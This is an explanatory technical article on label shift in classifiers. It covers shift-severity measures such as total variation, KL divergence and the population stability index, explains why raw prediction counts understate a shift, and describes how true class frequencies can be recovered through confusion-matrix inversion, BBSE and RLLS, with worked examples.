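# Estimating the severity of label shift from unlabelled test predictions

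## What is label shift, and what do a classifier's predictions reveal about it?

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are between a classifier's training data and the data it later labels, while the items within each class look the same. It is also called prior probability shift or, mostly in medicine, prevalence shift. It causes problems because a classifier's predictions depend partly on how common each class was in training, and because the people who run the classifier often have no labels for the new data.

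The standard example of label shift comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In August a team trains a pneumonia detector on the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. For several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model hasn't changed, so the patients must have, but 5% is only the predicted rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate is higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate it in doubtful cases. At the extreme, an X-ray might carry no information about the diagnosis. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) points out that a probabilistic classifier outputs the training prevalence for such an input, so this detector would give a 0.1% probability of pneumonia even during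 an epidemic.

### Label shift and covariate shift

Write x for the input, y for the class, p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Label shift means

q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y).

The training prior p(y), or p, is the set of class frequencies in the training data, and q(y), or q, is the set of class frequencies in the test data. In the pneumonia example, more people are ill in January than in August, but neither infected nor healthy lungs look different on an X-ray between the two months.

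The main rival assumption is covariate shift, under which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input does not (q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x)). Lipton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. In an invented example, 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.8%. When 5% have it and the coughing rates stay the same, that probability rises to 30%. Label shift therefore changes p(y|x), which is what the classifier learned to estimate.

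Under covariate shift, the 0.8% rate of pneumonia among coughing patients would stay the same, and only the amount of coughing could change. Even if every patient in the clinic coughed, the overall pneumonia rate could not exceed 0.8%, so a true rate of 5% would be impossible. A clinic full of coughing patients therefore suggests an epidemic if we assume label shift, but something like a smoky week if we assume covariate shift. Both assumptions can hold at once in unusual cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a label that the input fully determines.

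### When the assumption is plausible

The usual argument for label shift is causal. If the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, then a change in the number of sick people need not change what the sickness looks like. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call such tasks anticausal because the model predicts a cause from its effect. They also suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so label shift is possible when the biopsy provides the label. If the label is instead a doctor's visual verdict of "suspicious", editing the photograph could change it, and covariate shift is the more natural starting point.

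The same text can have both kinds of label. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, use online product reviews. A label for whether the reviewer recommends the product fits label shift, because the reviewer held that opinion before writing. A label for whether other readers find the review helpful fits covariate shift, because those readers are judging the words.

Label shift can also arise from how the training data were selected, even if nothing in the world has changed. Developers commonly train image classifiers on equal numbers of each class, as Lipton and colleagues note, and then use them where the classes are far from equal. Selecting training items purely by class changes p(y) but not p(x|y), so the label shift assumption holds more or less by construction.

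Label shift assumes that each class looks the same in the training and test data, but this assumption can easily fail. Tumours can look different on different scanners and in different demographic groups, which the survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats as a separate problem, conditional shift. Hospitals may also have different policies for labelling the same image.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) describes a failure that is harder to spot. In its example, half the population is over 40. In the training data, a disease affects 20% of the younger half and 40% of the older half; in the test data, it affects 10% and 50%. The overall rate is 30% in both, so the class frequencies are unchanged. But the share of sick people who are over 40 rises from two thirds to five sixths, so any symptom that varies with age now has a different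 distribution among the sick. A change in the population's age mix can have the same effect, even though the disease still causes the symptoms.

The label shift assumption can also fail for diseases defined by a cut-off. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) consider conditions such as diabetes, where a patient counts as ill above a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. If everyone's glucose drifts upwards, more people cross the line, but the typical patient also ends up further above it and becomes easier to detect, so q(y) and p(x|y) both change. In their simulation, the shares of sick and of healthy people classified correctly each varied by 30% as prevalence changed.

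So "diseases cause symptoms" is weaker support for assuming label shift than it sounds, and real data bear this out. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) used five sets of patients, with dengue prevalence ranging from 16% to 61%. They trained a model on each set, applied it to the others, and corrected its probabilities for the true prevalence in the new set, which is the appropriate correction under label shift. This improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairings. However, none of the three methods they tried for estimating prevalence from the model's predictions was consistently reliable. These results are roughly what one would expect if label shift were only a fair approximation to these data.

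*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses a weaker version of the assumption, called "relaxed" label shift. It allows the distribution of inputs within each class to differ by up to a small distance ε, for instance because hospitals have different equipment.

### What there is to work with

Someone in the hospital's position has labelled source data, drawn from the same distribution as the training set, and unlabelled test items with the classifier's predictions for them. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) sets the problem up this way. Estimating q from these data is called quantification. The classifier's accuracy on the test data is also unknown. Castro and colleagues note that data from real use arrive without correct labels, which makes performance difficult or impossible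 to assess.

A classifier's predictions can be summarised as a predicted class distribution in two ways. A hard count assigns each item to its most probable class and takes the share of items in each class. A soft count averages the predicted probabilities. If a model gives three patients pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the hard count for pneumonia is 1/3 and the soft count is 1/2. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) calls these methods "classify and count" and "probabilistic classify and count", their common names in the quantification literature.

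A soft count uses the predicted probabilities directly, which is safe only if they are calibrated on the data being counted. Calibration, which has weaker and stronger forms, means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies: of the items given a probability of 0.8, about 80% belong to the class. Wu and Resnick warn against assuming that an off-the-shelf classifier is calibrated, since deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Calibration is also different from accuracy. As Moreo notes, a prediction with a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.60 still has a 40% chance of being wrong. Calibration also depends on the distribution, so the cough model that outputs 0.8% for every coughing patient can be perfectly calibrated in August but badly miscalibrated in January.

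### From true frequencies to predicted ones

The link between q and the hard count is the confusion matrix, the table that gives, for each true class, how often the classifier predicts each class. Labelled source data are enough to estimate it. Here is one for an invented classifier with three classes:

| | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts class 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
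| Predicts class 2 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Predicts class 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Each column adds up to 1. The diagonal holds the recall of each class, the share of its items that the classifier labels correctly. Recall is 0.95 for class 1 but only 0.50 for class 3, and the classifier labels 30% of class 3 items as class 1. The training prior is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), so class 1 was sixteen times as common as class 3, an example of class imbalance.

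Label shift makes this table portable. The prediction, written ŷ, depends on the input and nothing else. If the inputs within a class keep their distribution, the predictions within that class must keep theirs too:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

Lipton and colleagues prove this as their first lemma. To get the share of test items predicted as class i, take each true class j, multiply its frequency by the rate at which its items receive the label i, and add up:

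q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j).

The predicted distribution equals the confusion matrix times the true class frequencies. The same relation holds for soft counts if the matrix lists average predicted probabilities instead of prediction rates. The relation requires only that the distribution of the classifier's outputs within each class stay the same, which is a weaker condition than full label shift. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* calls it the weak prior probability shift assumption. For example, the relation still holds if a new scanner tints every image but the tint doesn't change the predictions.

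Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, imagine a binary classifier that looks for a particular value, such as security or achievement, in political texts. It finds half of the sentences that express the value and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 14% of the sentences in party manifestos express the value, the classifier flags 7% of all sentences correctly and 4.3% by mistake, for a total of 11.3%. In news articles, where the true share is 6%, the total is 7.7%. The classifier therefore underestimates the share in manifestos and overestimates it in news articles, even though its error rates are the same in both.

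We can answer the pneumonia question with the same arithmetic. Suppose the detector has a recall of 70%. If it flagged 0.1% of patients in August, when 0.1% were ill, it must have wrongly flagged about 0.03% of the healthy ones. If it flags 5% in January, and its recall and false positive rate haven't changed, then about 7.1% of patients actually have pneumonia; the true rate would be 5% only if the detector were perfect.

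Now let the three-class classifier meet test data in which the true frequencies are (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Out of 1,000 test items, 400 belong to class 1, and the classifier labels 380 of them correctly. It also puts 75 of the 300 items of class 2 and 90 of the 300 items of class 3 into class 1. That makes 545 items, a predicted share of 0.545. For class 3 the sum is 4 + 15 + 150 = 169 items. The full results, with the same calculation for the source data alongside, are:

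| | Training prior p | Predicted on source data | True test frequencies q | Predicted on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.80 | 0.8125 | 0.40 | 0.545 |
| Class 2 | 0.15 | 0.147 | 0.30 | 0.286 |
| Class 3 | 0.05 | 0.0405 | 0.30 | 0.169 |

The predicted distribution differs from the true one even on source data, where nothing has shifted, because the classifier overcounts class 1 slightly and undercounts class 3. The gap is much wider on the test data. Class 3's true share grows sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.30, but its predicted share grows only about fourfold, from 0.0405 to 0.169. Someone who took the predictions as the truth would think class 1 still made up more than half of the data.

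The predictions can at least show whether the class mix has changed. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the predicted distribution on test data equals the one on source data exactly when q equals p. This requires that every test class also occurs in training and that the confusion matrix is invertible, so that no two class mixes produce the same predicted distribution. Invertibility also makes it possible to recover q from the predicted distribution.

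All of this depends on the label shift assumption, which we cannot check from the hard count. Suppose the class frequencies had stayed at (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), but a new camera had degraded the images of class 1, so that the classifier recognised about 62% of them instead of 95% and put about 21% into class 2 and 17% into class 3. The predicted distribution would again be (0.545, 0.286, 0.169), even though there was no label shift.

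## How is the departure from the training prior measured, and why does the raw figure usually understate the shift?

In the running example, class 1 falls from 80% of the data to 40%, class 2 doubles and class 3 grows sixfold. Shift severity summarises these changes as a single distance between the training prior p and the test class frequencies q. Researchers use at least half a dozen formulas for this distance, and the choice can change which of two shifts looks larger. Since q is unknown, a raw severity figure uses the predicted class distribution instead, which usually understates the shift.

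### The candidate measures

Total variation distance is the simplest measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

In the example the differences are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.25, so the total variation is 0.40. At least 40% of the test items would therefore have to change class to restore the training mix. The other 60% is the overlap between the two distributions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends the overlap to banks because it is easy to explain to people without statistical training.

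Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

KL(q‖p) is the average, over test items, of the logarithm of the importance weight q/p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the example gives 0.47 nats. The order of p and q matters, since KL(p‖q) is 0.36 nats.

The population stability index (PSI) removes the asymmetry by adding the two directions together:

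PSI(p, q) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The index is 0.83 here. Banks use it to check whether their current customers still resemble those used to build a credit-scoring model, and du Pisanie and colleagues call it "something of an industry standard" for this. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality metrics for medical AI, also lists it, with the synonyms Jeffreys divergence and symmetrised KL divergence.

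Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The midpoint contains every class that either distribution contains, so the result is finite and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the example, it is 0.096 nats.

Hellinger distance works with square roots and runs from 0 to 1:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

Here it is 0.32. Moreo mentions some quantification methods that use Hellinger distance and others that use the Topsøe divergence, which is twice the JS divergence.

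The last candidate starts from the importance weights themselves, wᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ, which are 0.5, 2 and 6 in the example. Without any shift they would all be 1, so the vector w − 1 = (−0.5, 1, 5) holds the relative change in each class. There are several ways to reduce it to a single number. Its ordinary Euclidean length is 5.12, nearly all of it from class 3. Weighting each squared entry by the class's training frequency gives a less lopsided figure:

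‖w − 1‖ₚ = √(Σᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ − 1)²) = 1.26.

The square of this, 1.6, is the chi-square divergence. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) define it, along with several other divergences, in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. Du Pisanie and colleagues also describe a credit-scoring test that compares the largest absolute entry, here 5, with a tolerance. A bank sets a lower tolerance when it has more to lose from an inaccurate model.

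### Rare, empty and numerous classes

Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, compared nine measures used to score estimated class frequencies against the true ones. Measuring a shift also means comparing two class distributions, so most of the arguments apply there too.

One of these arguments is about whether a change of a given size should count for more in a rare class. Sebastiani gives the example of estimating how often a disease causes death. A rise from 0.01% to 1.01% could look like an epidemic, but a rise from 10% to 11% would not. Total variation is 0.01 in both cases, but the disease's contribution is about 50 times larger in the first case for the PSI and 1,000 times larger for the chi-square divergence. Extra weight for rare classes isn't always desirable, though. If an airline that overbooks its flights underestimates the share of no-shows by five percentage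 points, the same number of seats will be empty whether the true share is 10% or 20%.

The measures also differ in what happens when a class is missing altogether:

| Measure | Range | Symmetric? | Extra weight on rare classes | Class absent from test data | Class absent from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | None | Finite | Finite |
| KL(q‖p) | 0 to ∞ | No | Some | Finite | Infinite |
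| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to 0.69 | Yes | Some | Finite | Finite |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | Yes | Some | Finite | Finite |
| PSI | 0 to ∞ | Yes | Some | Infinite | Infinite |
| ‖w − 1‖ₚ | 0 to ∞ | No | Most | Finite | Infinite |

The infinite values in the last column matter less than they seem to, because a class absent from the training data is a problem for any method based on label shift. In the running example, KL(q‖p) has the training prior in the denominator and cannot exceed ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. It would reach that value if every test item belonged to class 3.

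In practice, a classifier may never predict a rare class, which makes the PSI infinite. The usual remedy, which Sebastiani also uses, is to add a small constant to every frequency, typically half of one item's share of the sample, and rescale. If the classifier assigns none of 1,000 test items to class 3, that class contributes 0.23 to the PSI after smoothing. If it assigns none of 100,000 items to class 3, the contribution is 0.46. The predicted share is zero both times, but the smoothed figure doubles because the sample is larger. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, makes a similar adjustment to an error measure and accepts this side effect, on the grounds that an estimate of zero is worse among thousands of items than among ten. That is reasonable for scoring an estimate, but awkward for comparing the severity of two shifts.

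Figures from problems with different numbers of classes can be hard to compare. Absolute error, the most common measure in Sebastiani's survey of the quantification literature, averages the absolute differences over the classes, so it equals twice the total variation divided by the number of classes. A total variation of 0.40 gives an absolute error of 0.27 with three classes and 0.008 with a hundred. The other measures depend on how finely the classes are divided. Merging classes 2 and 3 in the running example leaves total variation at 0.40, because both classes grew, but lowers the KL divergence from 0.47 to 0.38.

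### There is no standard index

No single index is standard for label shift, though the PSI comes closest in credit scoring. Absolute error and KL divergence are the most common choices in quantification, but Sebastiani found "no consensus" there and hardly any debate. None of the nine measures had all the properties Sebastiani considered desirable. Sebastiani favoured absolute error where a class's rarity shouldn't matter and relative absolute error where it should. For a shift from p to q, relative absolute error is the average of |wᵢ − 1|, which is 2.17 in the running example.

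The name a paper gives its index may not match the formula. In *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure the shift between training and test classes with what they call JS divergence, but their printed formula is the PSI with a minus sign in front. They place their test sets along an axis according to this figure and score each method by the area under its accuracy curve, so a different index would space the test sets differently and change the scores.

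The PSI has conventional thresholds. Du Pisanie and colleagues report Lewis's version, in which values below 0.1 indicate no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and higher values a substantial one. *Metric Hub* puts the upper threshold at 0.2, so a value of 0.22 is "significant" by its rule but small by Lewis's. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider such rules hard to justify statistically, partly because the amount of change that chance alone produces depends on the sample size and the number of groups. The rules also come from monitoring quantities that a bank can record directly, such as a customer's income, rather than a classifier's predictions.

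Total variation is a sensible default because it is always finite and easy to interpret. Reporting the importance weights as well helps if rare classes matter.

### The raw figures in the running example

The classifier's owner sees only the predicted distribution, (0.545, 0.286, 0.169). The two natural comparisons are with the training prior, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and with the distribution that the classifier predicts on source data, (0.8125, 0.147, 0.0405).

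| Measure | True shift | Test predictions against training prior | Test predictions against source predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.255 | 0.2675 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.096 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Hellinger | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| PSI | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| ‖w − 1‖ₚ | 1.26 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Every raw figure is too low, whichever reference we use. The KL divergence and the PSI lose more than half of their value.

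In this case the PSI is still above both thresholds, but for a milder shift it can fall below them. Suppose the true test frequencies were (0.59, 0.23, 0.18), with class 3 more than tripled. The true PSI would be 0.26, a substantial change by Lewis's rule. The classifier would predict (0.672, 0.221, 0.107), and the PSI against the training prior would be 0.093, which counts as no substantial change under the same rule.

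### Why predictions understate the shift

The cause is the confusion matrix. Call its columns c₁, c₂ and c₃:

- c₁ = (0.95, 0.04, 0.01)
- c₂ = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05)
- c₃ = (0.30, 0.20, 0.50)

We can turn the training mix into the test mix by replacing items. Class 1 loses 40% of the data, of which 15% becomes class 2 and 25% becomes class 3. Replacing a class 1 item with a class 2 item changes the distribution of its prediction from c₁ to c₂. The predicted distribution therefore moves by

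Cq − Cp = 0.15(c₂ − c₁) + 0.25(c₃ − c₁),

where C is the confusion matrix. If the classifier were perfect, the columns would not overlap and each replacement would show up in full. But this classifier already labels 4% of class 1 items as class 2, and it still labels 25% of class 2 items as class 1, so some replacements leave the predicted label unchanged. The total variation distance between c₁ and c₂ is 0.70, and between c₁ and c₃ it is 0.65. The predictions can therefore move by at most 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.2675. They move by exactly that much here, because both kinds of replacement take predictions away from class 1 and add them to classes 2 and 3, so nothing cancels out.

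The same argument works for any label shift. We can always get from p to q by replacing a share of the items equal to TV(p, q). Let η be the largest total variation distance between any two columns. Each replacement moves the predictions by at most η times its share, and the triangle inequality lets us add these movements up:

TV(Cp, Cq) ≤ η · TV(p, q), where η = maxⱼ,ₖ TV(cⱼ, cₖ).

The Dobrushin coefficient, or contraction factor, η is never more than 1, so two predicted distributions are never further apart than the true ones. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds whenever information passes through a noisy step. For this classifier, η is 0.70, and the observed ratio of predicted to true distance is 0.2675/0.40, or 0.67.

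Polyanskiy and Wu give a theorem that the same factor limits every f-divergence, not just total variation. An f-divergence is a measure of the form Σᵢ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ), with f convex and f(1) = 0. The family includes KL and JS divergence, the PSI, the chi-square divergence and the squared Hellinger distance. It does not include the plain Euclidean length of w − 1, which can grow when a classifier spreads one expanding class over several rarely used labels.

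The limit is often loose for the other measures, and KL divergence usually shrinks more than total variation. For a two-class classifier with a 10% error rate in each class, total variation shrinks to exactly 80% of its true value. Polyanskiy and Wu give a formula for this symmetric case which shows that KL divergence shrinks to at most 64%, the square of 80%. In the running example, the KL divergence between test and source predictions is 46% of the true value.

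With two classes, the contraction factor is the recall minus the false positive rate, and total variation shrinks by exactly this factor. This follows from the two-class mixing formula in Tasche's (2017) *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift*. Under that formula, raising the true share of positives by one percentage point raises the predicted share by (recall − false positive rate) of a point. Yeste and Rosso's hypothetical political text classifier has a recall of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.05, so its factor is 0.45, and a true difference of 8 points between manifestos and news articles came out as 3.6 points.

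The factor η also gives a lower limit on the true shift. If the total variation between source and test predictions is 0.2675 and η is 0.70, the true shift is at least 0.2675/0.70, or about 0.38. It gives no upper limit, because η describes only the pair of classes that the classifier separates best. A shift between classes 2 and 3 would appear at half its true size, and a shift between two classes with identical columns would not change the distribution of predictions. Recovering q requires the whole matrix.

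With many classes, the factor is much less informative. A classifier for a hundred kinds of object will probably have at least one pair of classes, such as cats and lorries, to which it never assigns the same label. Then η is 1, and the inequality guarantees only that the raw figure does not overstate the shift. The raw figure could still greatly understate a shift from cats to dogs.

All of this assumes that the distribution of predictions within each class stays the same. The degraded camera described earlier produced the same predicted distribution without any label shift, so the raw figure overstated the shift in that case.

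### Which reference to use

The contraction result compares test predictions with source predictions. Source predictions are the better reference because the classifier's errors affect both sides, so if the class mix hasn't changed, the figure is zero apart from sampling noise.

Comparing test predictions with the training label frequencies measures the classifier's bias along with the shift. The classifier in the running example predicts class 1 slightly too often even on source data, so the total variation from the training prior is 0.0125 when there is no shift. The bias can also make a small shift look bigger. If the true test frequencies were (0.81, 0.145, 0.045), the true total variation would be 0.01, but the total variation between the test predictions and the training prior would be 0.019. Measured against source predictions instead, it would be 0.007, which is too low, as the contraction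 result implies.

A shift in the other direction can fail to show up in the predictions at all. If the true frequencies were about (0.781, 0.150, 0.069), class 3 would have grown by almost 40%, but the predicted frequencies would still exactly match the training prior of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), because the additional class 3 items would just make up for the ones the classifier normally misses.

By the triangle inequality, the total variation figures from the two references differ by at most 0.0125 for this classifier. A difference of that size hardly matters when the figure is about 0.26, but it matters a lot when it is 0.02. The gap would be wider for a classifier with a stronger bias.

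The source predictions should come from items the model did not train on. Forman notes that a classifier separates its own training examples too well, and uses cross-validation instead, repeatedly training the model on part of the data and scoring the rest until every item has a score. A heavily overfitted model reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, so using its predictions on the training set as the reference would amount to using the training prior. The reference requires only inputs from the source distribution, but estimating the confusion matrix and the contraction factor also requires labels.

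### The bias of "classify and count"

Quantification researchers call this problem the bias of classify and count (also called the hard count). Forman trained a classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative examples, then varied the share of positives in the test set. The classifier's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was nearly 90%, but it still overcounted positives when they were rare and undercounted them when they were common.

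Forman then ran a much larger experiment on 21 text classification tasks, with training sets of different sizes and class mixes. When 20% of the test items were positive, more training data did not bring the hard count to 20%. Forman wrote that the method is "always tuned for a specific percentage of positives". Matching the training mix to the test mix didn't fix this either, since the count was most accurate when about 30% of the training items were positive.

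We can work out which percentage a given classifier is tuned for. With two classes, the count is right when the false positives exactly replace the missed positives, which happens at a true share of

false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − recall).

Yeste and Rosso's classifier counts correctly when the true share is 9.1%. This lies between the true shares in news articles and manifestos, which explains why its two errors went in opposite directions. The three-class classifier counts correctly when the true mix is (0.838, 0.132, 0.030). For any other mix, the contraction result implies that the predicted distribution is at least 30% closer to this point than the true distribution is. The point depends only on the classifier's error rates, however the test data have changed.

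High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Sebastiani explains that accuracy depends on the total number of false positives and false negatives, while the error in a count depends on the difference between them. In the running example of 1,000 test items, the classifier misses 150 items of class 3 and wrongly assigns 19 others to it, so its count is 131 too low. A less accurate classifier would count better if its errors balanced. Forman points out that errors are unlikely to balance when one class is rare, because a classifier trained for accuracy favours the majority class, as in the pneumonia example.

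Forman makes an exception for tasks where the classes are very easy to separate, such as telling German news articles from English ones, because the count is then nearly right for any class mix. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* describes classify and count as biased except under a few restrictive conditions, and Moreo treats it as a weak baseline that any proper quantification method should beat under label shift.

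## How can the true test class frequencies be recovered from predictions?

Estimating the test class frequencies q and then measuring how far the estimate lies from the training prior p gives a corrected severity figure. In the running example, a good estimate of q would raise the total variation from the raw value of about 0.27 to near the true value of 0.40. One family of methods estimates q by inverting the confusion matrix, and the other searches for the class mix that best explains the classifier's probabilities. Both rely on the label shift assumption.

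### Inverting the confusion matrix

With two classes, one line of algebra recovers the true share of positives:

true share = (predicted share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

This calculation showed that 7.1% of patients had pneumonia when 5% were flagged for it. Tasche traces the formula to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck on screening tests. Epidemiologists now usually call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Forman named it "adjusted count" in machine learning. Lipton and colleagues learned of the epidemiological version only after submitting their own, more general one.

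With more classes, we multiply the predicted distribution by the inverse of the confusion matrix. If the classifier predicts classes 1, 2 and 3 for shares a, b and c of the test items, inverting the matrix of the running example gives

q₁ = 1.073a − 0.347b − 0.505c

q₂ = −0.057a + 1.489b − 0.562c

q₃ = −0.016a − 0.142b + 2.066c.

Substituting the observed shares, (0.545, 0.286, 0.169), gives the true frequencies, (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). In the last line, each class 3 item the classifier finds counts for about two, because it recognises only half of them. The negative terms remove items of other classes that it mislabelled as class 3.

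Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, solves for the importance weights w = q/p directly. It uses a joint confusion matrix, J, in which each entry is the share of all source items with a given true class and a given prediction. To get J, multiply each column of the ordinary confusion matrix by that class's training frequency:

| | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 |
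|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts class 1 | 0.760 | 0.0375 | 0.015 |
| Predicts class 2 | 0.032 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Predicts class 3 | 0.008 | 0.0075 | 0.025 |

The predicted test distribution equals Jw, and solving for w gives the weights (0.5, 2, 6). Multiplying each weight by its class's training prior gives q, the true test class frequencies.

The method is called "black box" because it needs only the classifier's predictions. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, because the matrix contains its error rates and inverting the matrix corrects for them. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the source and test samples grow, if every test class occurs in training and the matrix is invertible.

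The corrected estimate of q, unlike the raw one, should be compared with the training prior, because inversion has already removed the classifier's errors.

### The error bound

With finite samples, both the confusion matrix and the predicted distribution contain noise, and inversion amplifies it. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (A/σ²) · (‖w‖² ln n / n + k ln m / m),

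where ŵ is the estimate, n the number of labelled source items, m the number of test items, k the number of classes and A a constant.

The most important term is σ, the smallest singular value of J. Changing the weights by a vector of length 1 moves the predicted distribution by at least σ, and by exactly σ in the worst direction. A small σ therefore means very different weights can produce almost the same predicted distribution. In the running example, σ is about 0.024, so 1/σ² is about 1,700. If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart at all, σ is zero and the method fails.

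Rare classes make σ small however good the classifier is. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the training frequency of the rarest class, and no classifier gives a larger σ. This maximum is 0.05 in the running example and 0.001 for the August pneumonia data. With a balanced training set of k classes, σ can be as large as 1/k.

The squared length of the weights, ‖w‖², multiplies the source term because any error in a column of J is multiplied by that class's weight. Without a shift, ‖w‖² would be 3, but in the running example it is about 40, mostly because of class 3. Large shifts are therefore harder to measure than small ones. More unlabelled test data shrink only the second term, so once m is large, the remaining error comes from the labelled source data, and only collecting more of them can reduce it.

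The bound shows what affects the error but is less useful for predicting its size. It applies only when n, the number of source items, exceeds 80 ln n/σ², which is about two million in the running example. A direct calculation is much less pessimistic. With the confusion matrix known exactly and 1,000 test items, the standard error of q₃ is about 0.025, roughly twice that of the raw predicted share.

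The same noise is much larger in the weights. An error of 0.025 in q₃ becomes an error of 0.5 in w₃, because w₃ is q₃ divided by 0.05. A measure built on w − 1 can therefore depend almost entirely on a badly estimated weight for one rare class. A second inequality from Lipton and colleagues bounds the error in q by the error in the weights times the largest training frequency, plus a term for sampling error in the training frequencies. The larger error in the weights is a good reason to summarise a corrected shift by total variation, which is computed from q directly.

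### Negative and wild weights

The inversion does not guarantee a valid set of frequencies. Suppose the true test mix is (0.70, 0.30, 0), so class 3 has disappeared. On average, the classifier will still assign 22 of 1,000 items to class 3 by mistake. If chance reduces this to 15, with the other seven going to class 1, the estimate for q₃ is −0.015 and the weight is −0.29.

With two classes, the adjusted count goes below zero whenever the predicted share is lower than the false positive rate, and above one whenever it is higher than the recall. According to Tasche, this may happen because limited data led to poor estimates of the error rates or of the scores behind the classifier, or because the change is not a label shift. An impossible estimate is therefore worth investigating before adjusting it to lie between zero and one.

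A nearly singular matrix can produce estimates that are far too large, even when their sign is possible. If recall exceeds the false positive rate by only 0.02, an error of one percentage point in the predicted share moves the estimate by 50 points. Matrices easily become nearly singular when there are hundreds of classes and few examples of some of them. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024), in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, tested BBSE on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After balanced training, the mean squared error of BBSE's weights was between 0.06 and 0.13. After training on ImageNet-LT, where some classes are far rarer than others, it ranged from 320,000 to 12 billion. The true weights are also larger in that setting, which increases every method's error, but other methods' errors stayed below 100.

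The simplest remedy is clipping, which sets negative frequencies to zero and rescales the rest. In the example with 15 predictions of class 3, this gives (0.70, 0.30, 0), which happens to match the true frequencies. A neater version finds the valid distribution whose implied predictions are closest to the observed ones. Ye and colleagues mention a variant of BBSE with such a non-negativity constraint. But when a class is absent, clipping removes negative errors and keeps positive ones, so the average estimate is too high. Clipping also doesn't correct a positive weight that is far too large.

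A soft confusion matrix, which lists average predicted probabilities instead of prediction rates, addresses the problem of a near-singular matrix directly. If a classifier never makes a rare class its top prediction, the hard matrix has a row of zeros and no inverse. But if the classifier gives that class an average probability of 0.30 on items of that class and 0.02 on others, the soft matrix still distinguishes the two groups. Lipton and colleagues suggest soft predictions for this situation. Soft predictions reduced BBSE's error to between 12 and 28 in the ImageNet-LT tests.

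Regularised Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS) accepts some bias in return for less noise. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, write the weights as w = 1 + θ, so θ = 0 means no shift. They then choose the θ that minimises

‖Jθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the difference between the test and source predictions. The first part asks θ to explain the change in predictions, and the second penalises large shifts. The penalty uses the length of θ rather than its square because a squared penalty might shrink a genuinely large shift too much.

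The estimated weights depend heavily on Δ. In the running example, b is (−0.2675, 0.139, 0.1285). Any Δ below about 0.025 leaves the weights at exactly (0.5, 2, 6), while any Δ above about 0.60 sets them all to 1, which is equivalent to reporting no shift. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that a hundredth of the value derived from their theory worked better.

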